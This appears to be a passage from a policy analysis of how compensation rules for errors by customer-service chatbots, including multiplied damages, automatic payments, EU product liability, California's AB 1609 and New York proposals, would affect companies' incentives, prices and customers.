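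Group claims often fail to get money to the people they were meant to help. In 2024 a British tribunal approved a settlement worth up to £25 million between a rail company and passengers who may have paid twice for part of their journey. Passengers had to apply for the money, and they received only about £216,000, less than 1% of the maximum. When a company knows which customers it misled, a court could avoid this problem by ordering the company to pay them directly.

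In the United States, companies can often prevent group claims through their contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law allowed AT&T to enforce a contract that made customers arbitrate such disputes individually, which few people will do over $30.

Multiplied damages take a different approach. If most customers never claim, the company can pay more to those who do. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that damages should rise as the chance of being held liable falls. At a compensation rate of 10%, the invented company would face the full $50 if each successful customer received

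($50 − $6) ÷ 0.1 = $440,

which is eleven times the $40 loss. Ordinary multipliers are much smaller. Massachusetts, for example, allows double or triple damages for knowing or wilful violations of its consumer law. Triple damages would leave the company's cost at $18.

| Rule | Share of errors compensated | Payment | Company's cost per error | Does it buy the $30 improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
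| No new rule | 10% | $40 | $10 | No |
| Triple damages | 10% | $120 | $18 | No |
| Automatic payment for half of errors | 55% | $40 | $28 | No |
| Automatic payment for all errors | 100% | $40 | $46 | Yes |
| Damages of eleven times the loss | 10% | $440 | $50 | Yes |

A large multiplier has two problems. Courts usually reserve extra damages for deliberate wrongdoing, and a company rarely intends its chatbot's mistakes. Larger payments also attract more claims. If the chance of winning $440 raised p from 0.1 to 0.3, the company would pay an average of $132 in compensation for an error that costs society $50, and it might withdraw a useful chatbot. The increase in claims also means that a smaller multiplier could work. Triple damages would raise the company's cost to the required $30 if they raised p to 0.2.

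Automatic compensation avoids this guesswork because it pays more people instead of paying a few people much more. Multipliers make more sense for errors that nobody can detect systematically, or for companies that hide their records.

### Why Europe's product liability law does little for a lost refund

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. Its use to a customer with a bad chatbot is limited because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

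Most chatbot errors cause none of these. A customer who loses a refund, pays a late fee or signs up for the wrong broadband deal suffers a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover by itself. The customer whose coffee machine broke has a better case, because that is property damage.

Even that customer would have to show that the bad advice made the software a defective product. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the false advice didn't make the printed newspaper defective under the older directive. The court might treat a chatbot differently, since the software itself produces the advice, but the new directive excludes information from its definition of a product.

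National contract and consumer law will therefore remain more important for refunds and fees. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Higher prices

A company that has to pay for its errors may raise its prices. The invented company now spends $200,000 a year on compensation. With full automatic compensation, it would buy the improvement and compensate the remaining 20,000 errors:

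$900,000 + 20,000 × $40 = $1.7 million.

If the company passed the whole $1.5 million increase on to customers, they would pay $1.50 more per conversation. But their uncompensated losses would fall from $2.3 million to $200,000, or by $2.10 per conversation. Before administrative costs, they would be better off by an average of 60 cents per conversation. The scheme is worthwhile only if finding the errors and sending the payments costs less than $600,000 a year.

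Higher prices also spread the losses across customers. Instead of losing a $40 refund, a customer pays a little more for each purchase, as with insurance. Some careful customers can fairly complain that they are paying for errors they would have caught, but most of them will probably miss an error at some point too.

In June 2026 CalChamber made a similar argument against AB 1609, warning of higher costs for consumers and worse service. The objection is stronger against rules on waiting times than against compensation. Under waiting-time rules, a company has to pay employees to be available even if its chatbot is excellent, whereas it pays less compensation if its chatbot is accurate.

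### Evasive answers

If a false answer costs a company $46 and a vague one costs it nothing, the company may make its chatbot vague. The chatbot could reply "please see our terms and conditions" to every question about refunds. It would make fewer false statements, but customers would have to find the answers themselves.

A chatbot that declines to answer harms the customer only if it offers no other help, such as a transfer to an employee. New York's proposal deals with this problem reasonably well because it covers both unresponsive and erroneous replies. A compensation scheme could do the same by treating an unanswered refund request as a claim after a fixed number of days, so the company gains nothing by delaying.

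AB 1609 also gives companies that dislike its phone rules a reason to close their phone lines before January 1, 2027. The law doesn't require a company to provide phone service if it offers none on that date, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. Closing the lines would leave people who find typing difficult worse off, even though the law was supposed to give them better access.

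The right to a person applies only during regular business hours, so the law is less likely to discourage companies from offering chatbots at night. This limit is sensible because a chatbot is often better than nothing at night.

### Small companies

Fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) warned New York's City Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions could cover ordinary customer service tools and burden small businesses. He was discussing a separate group of AI bills, but the concern also applies to the department's rule because the rule would cover companies of any size that do business in the city.

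A shop with two employees can't keep someone by the phone all day, but the rule is flexible enough to let it take messages and state when it will call back. Counting conversations is harder for a small shop, although a vendor could build the counting into its software once for all its customers.

California's $500 million revenue threshold avoids the problem, but a company can hold a million AI conversations a year and still fall below it, so its customers would get no new rights. A threshold based on the number of conversations would match the risk more closely.

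### False claims

Easier compensation will attract some people who aren't owed anything. If customers made false claims after 0.5% of the invented company's conversations and received $40 each time, the company would lose

1,000,000 × 0.005 × $40 = $200,000 a year.

It now pays the same amount in compensation to customers with real claims. The worry is realistic, since some Chinese merchants pay doubtful refund claims to avoid bad reviews.

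A scheme that pays anyone who says "your chatbot misled me" invites abuse. Abuse is much less likely if the company pays when its own records show an error, such as a wrongly refused refund, because the customer doesn't have to claim anything. For other errors, the company can check the chat log before it pays. A rule could therefore put the burden of proof on the company, let it use the log as evidence, and count a missing log in the customer's favour.
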